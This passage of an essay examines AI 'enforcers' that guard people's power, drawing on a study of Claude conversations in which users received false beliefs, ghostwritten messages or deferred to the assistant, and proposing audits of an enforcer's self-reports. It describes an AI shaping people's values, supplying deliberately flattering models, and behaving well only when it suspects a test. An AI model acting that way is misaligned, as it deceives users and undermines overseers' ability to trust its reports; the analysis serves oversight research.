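Over time, an authority might even gain from discouraging a goal. Heitzig and Potham expect to draw the list of possible goals from language models, which learn about human goals from what people have written. Suppose the list has five goals, one of which is a policy of 9. After a century of gentle discouragement, nobody writes about wanting that policy, and it drops off the list. Closing that option would once have cut a region's power from 2.3 bits to 2.0. Now the region has 2.0 bits whether the option is open or closed.

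### Advice that changes what people want

Some evidence on how AI affects people's goals comes from outside simulations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between members of the public and Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are false, their value judgments are not true to their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. This definition covers much of what empowerment leaves out, since someone could have many options and full control over the results and still choose among them according to another party's values.

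In one example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince them that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure them, without their noticing, into putting economic needs first when they would otherwise have protected the forest. Or it might write a public comment for them that doesn't reflect their views. In all three cases, an official record would show a citizen freely taking part in a local decision.

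The most common kind of severe case, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Some users asked the assistant for complete scripts for romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word. Others addressed it by titles such as "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

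That last group is the most relevant to an enforcer, because the assistant had no power to punish them. People can defer to an AI without any threat, so an enforcer might influence their goals even if they fully trusted it to keep to its mandate. Sharma and colleagues point out that deference is not always a loss, since people sometimes have good reasons to hand over a decision. It is a loss when the person ends up with false beliefs or acts against their own values.

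Satisfaction ratings would not have revealed the problem, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that the researchers had flagged for moderate or severe potential to disempower. Some users later had regrets, and one said of a message the assistant had drafted, "it wasn't me". Regret may therefore be a better sign than approval. But it requires people to remember what they valued before, and someone who grew up with the enforcer's advice might have no earlier values to remember.

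The study mostly measures the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the person did next or what they valued beforehand. Among conversations with user feedback, flagged ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, but the kinds of people who leave feedback may have changed. The study also had no comparison group of similar people who made the same decisions without an assistant, so it cannot show how much anyone's goals changed.

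### Checking the enforcer's figures

Two of the four people who wrote *Who's in Charge?* worked at the time for Anthropic, whose product they studied. They published unflattering results, which makes the study more credible. But the conversations are private, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the analysis. An enforcer that reported on its own effects would raise the same problem on a much larger scale.

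Calculating a region's power requires a model of the world, a model of how people behave, and the enforcer's plans for situations that may never arise. The enforcer would know its own plans best and might have the best models too. Computing limits are also a serious obstacle. According to *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), channel capacity takes so much computation that researchers often have to approximate it. Heitzig and Potham can calculate their own measure exactly only in small worlds.

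They call for independent red-teaming, in which outsiders deliberately look for faults. They worry that a system might learn "convenient" but inaccurate models of the world, and so overstate how much power people have. An enforcer that supplied the models could produce the same error on purpose. A second model built by outsiders would be a useful check only if it had not learned from the enforcer's data.

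People could test some of the figures without understanding the models. Suppose the enforcer reports that any region wanting a building limit of 7 has a 95 percent chance of getting it. If twenty regions try and only ten succeed, the figure is almost certainly wrong, since a result that bad would occur only about once in 90 million times if it were right. This test works only for goals that people pursue, because when everyone is afraid to try something, there are no attempts to count.

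Inspectors could fill that gap by paying randomly chosen regions to adopt policies that nobody had dared to try. If the enforcer intervened against policies that its mandate permits, the inspectors would have caught it breaking its promise. If it did nothing, they would know only that it tolerates such policies when it may be facing a test.
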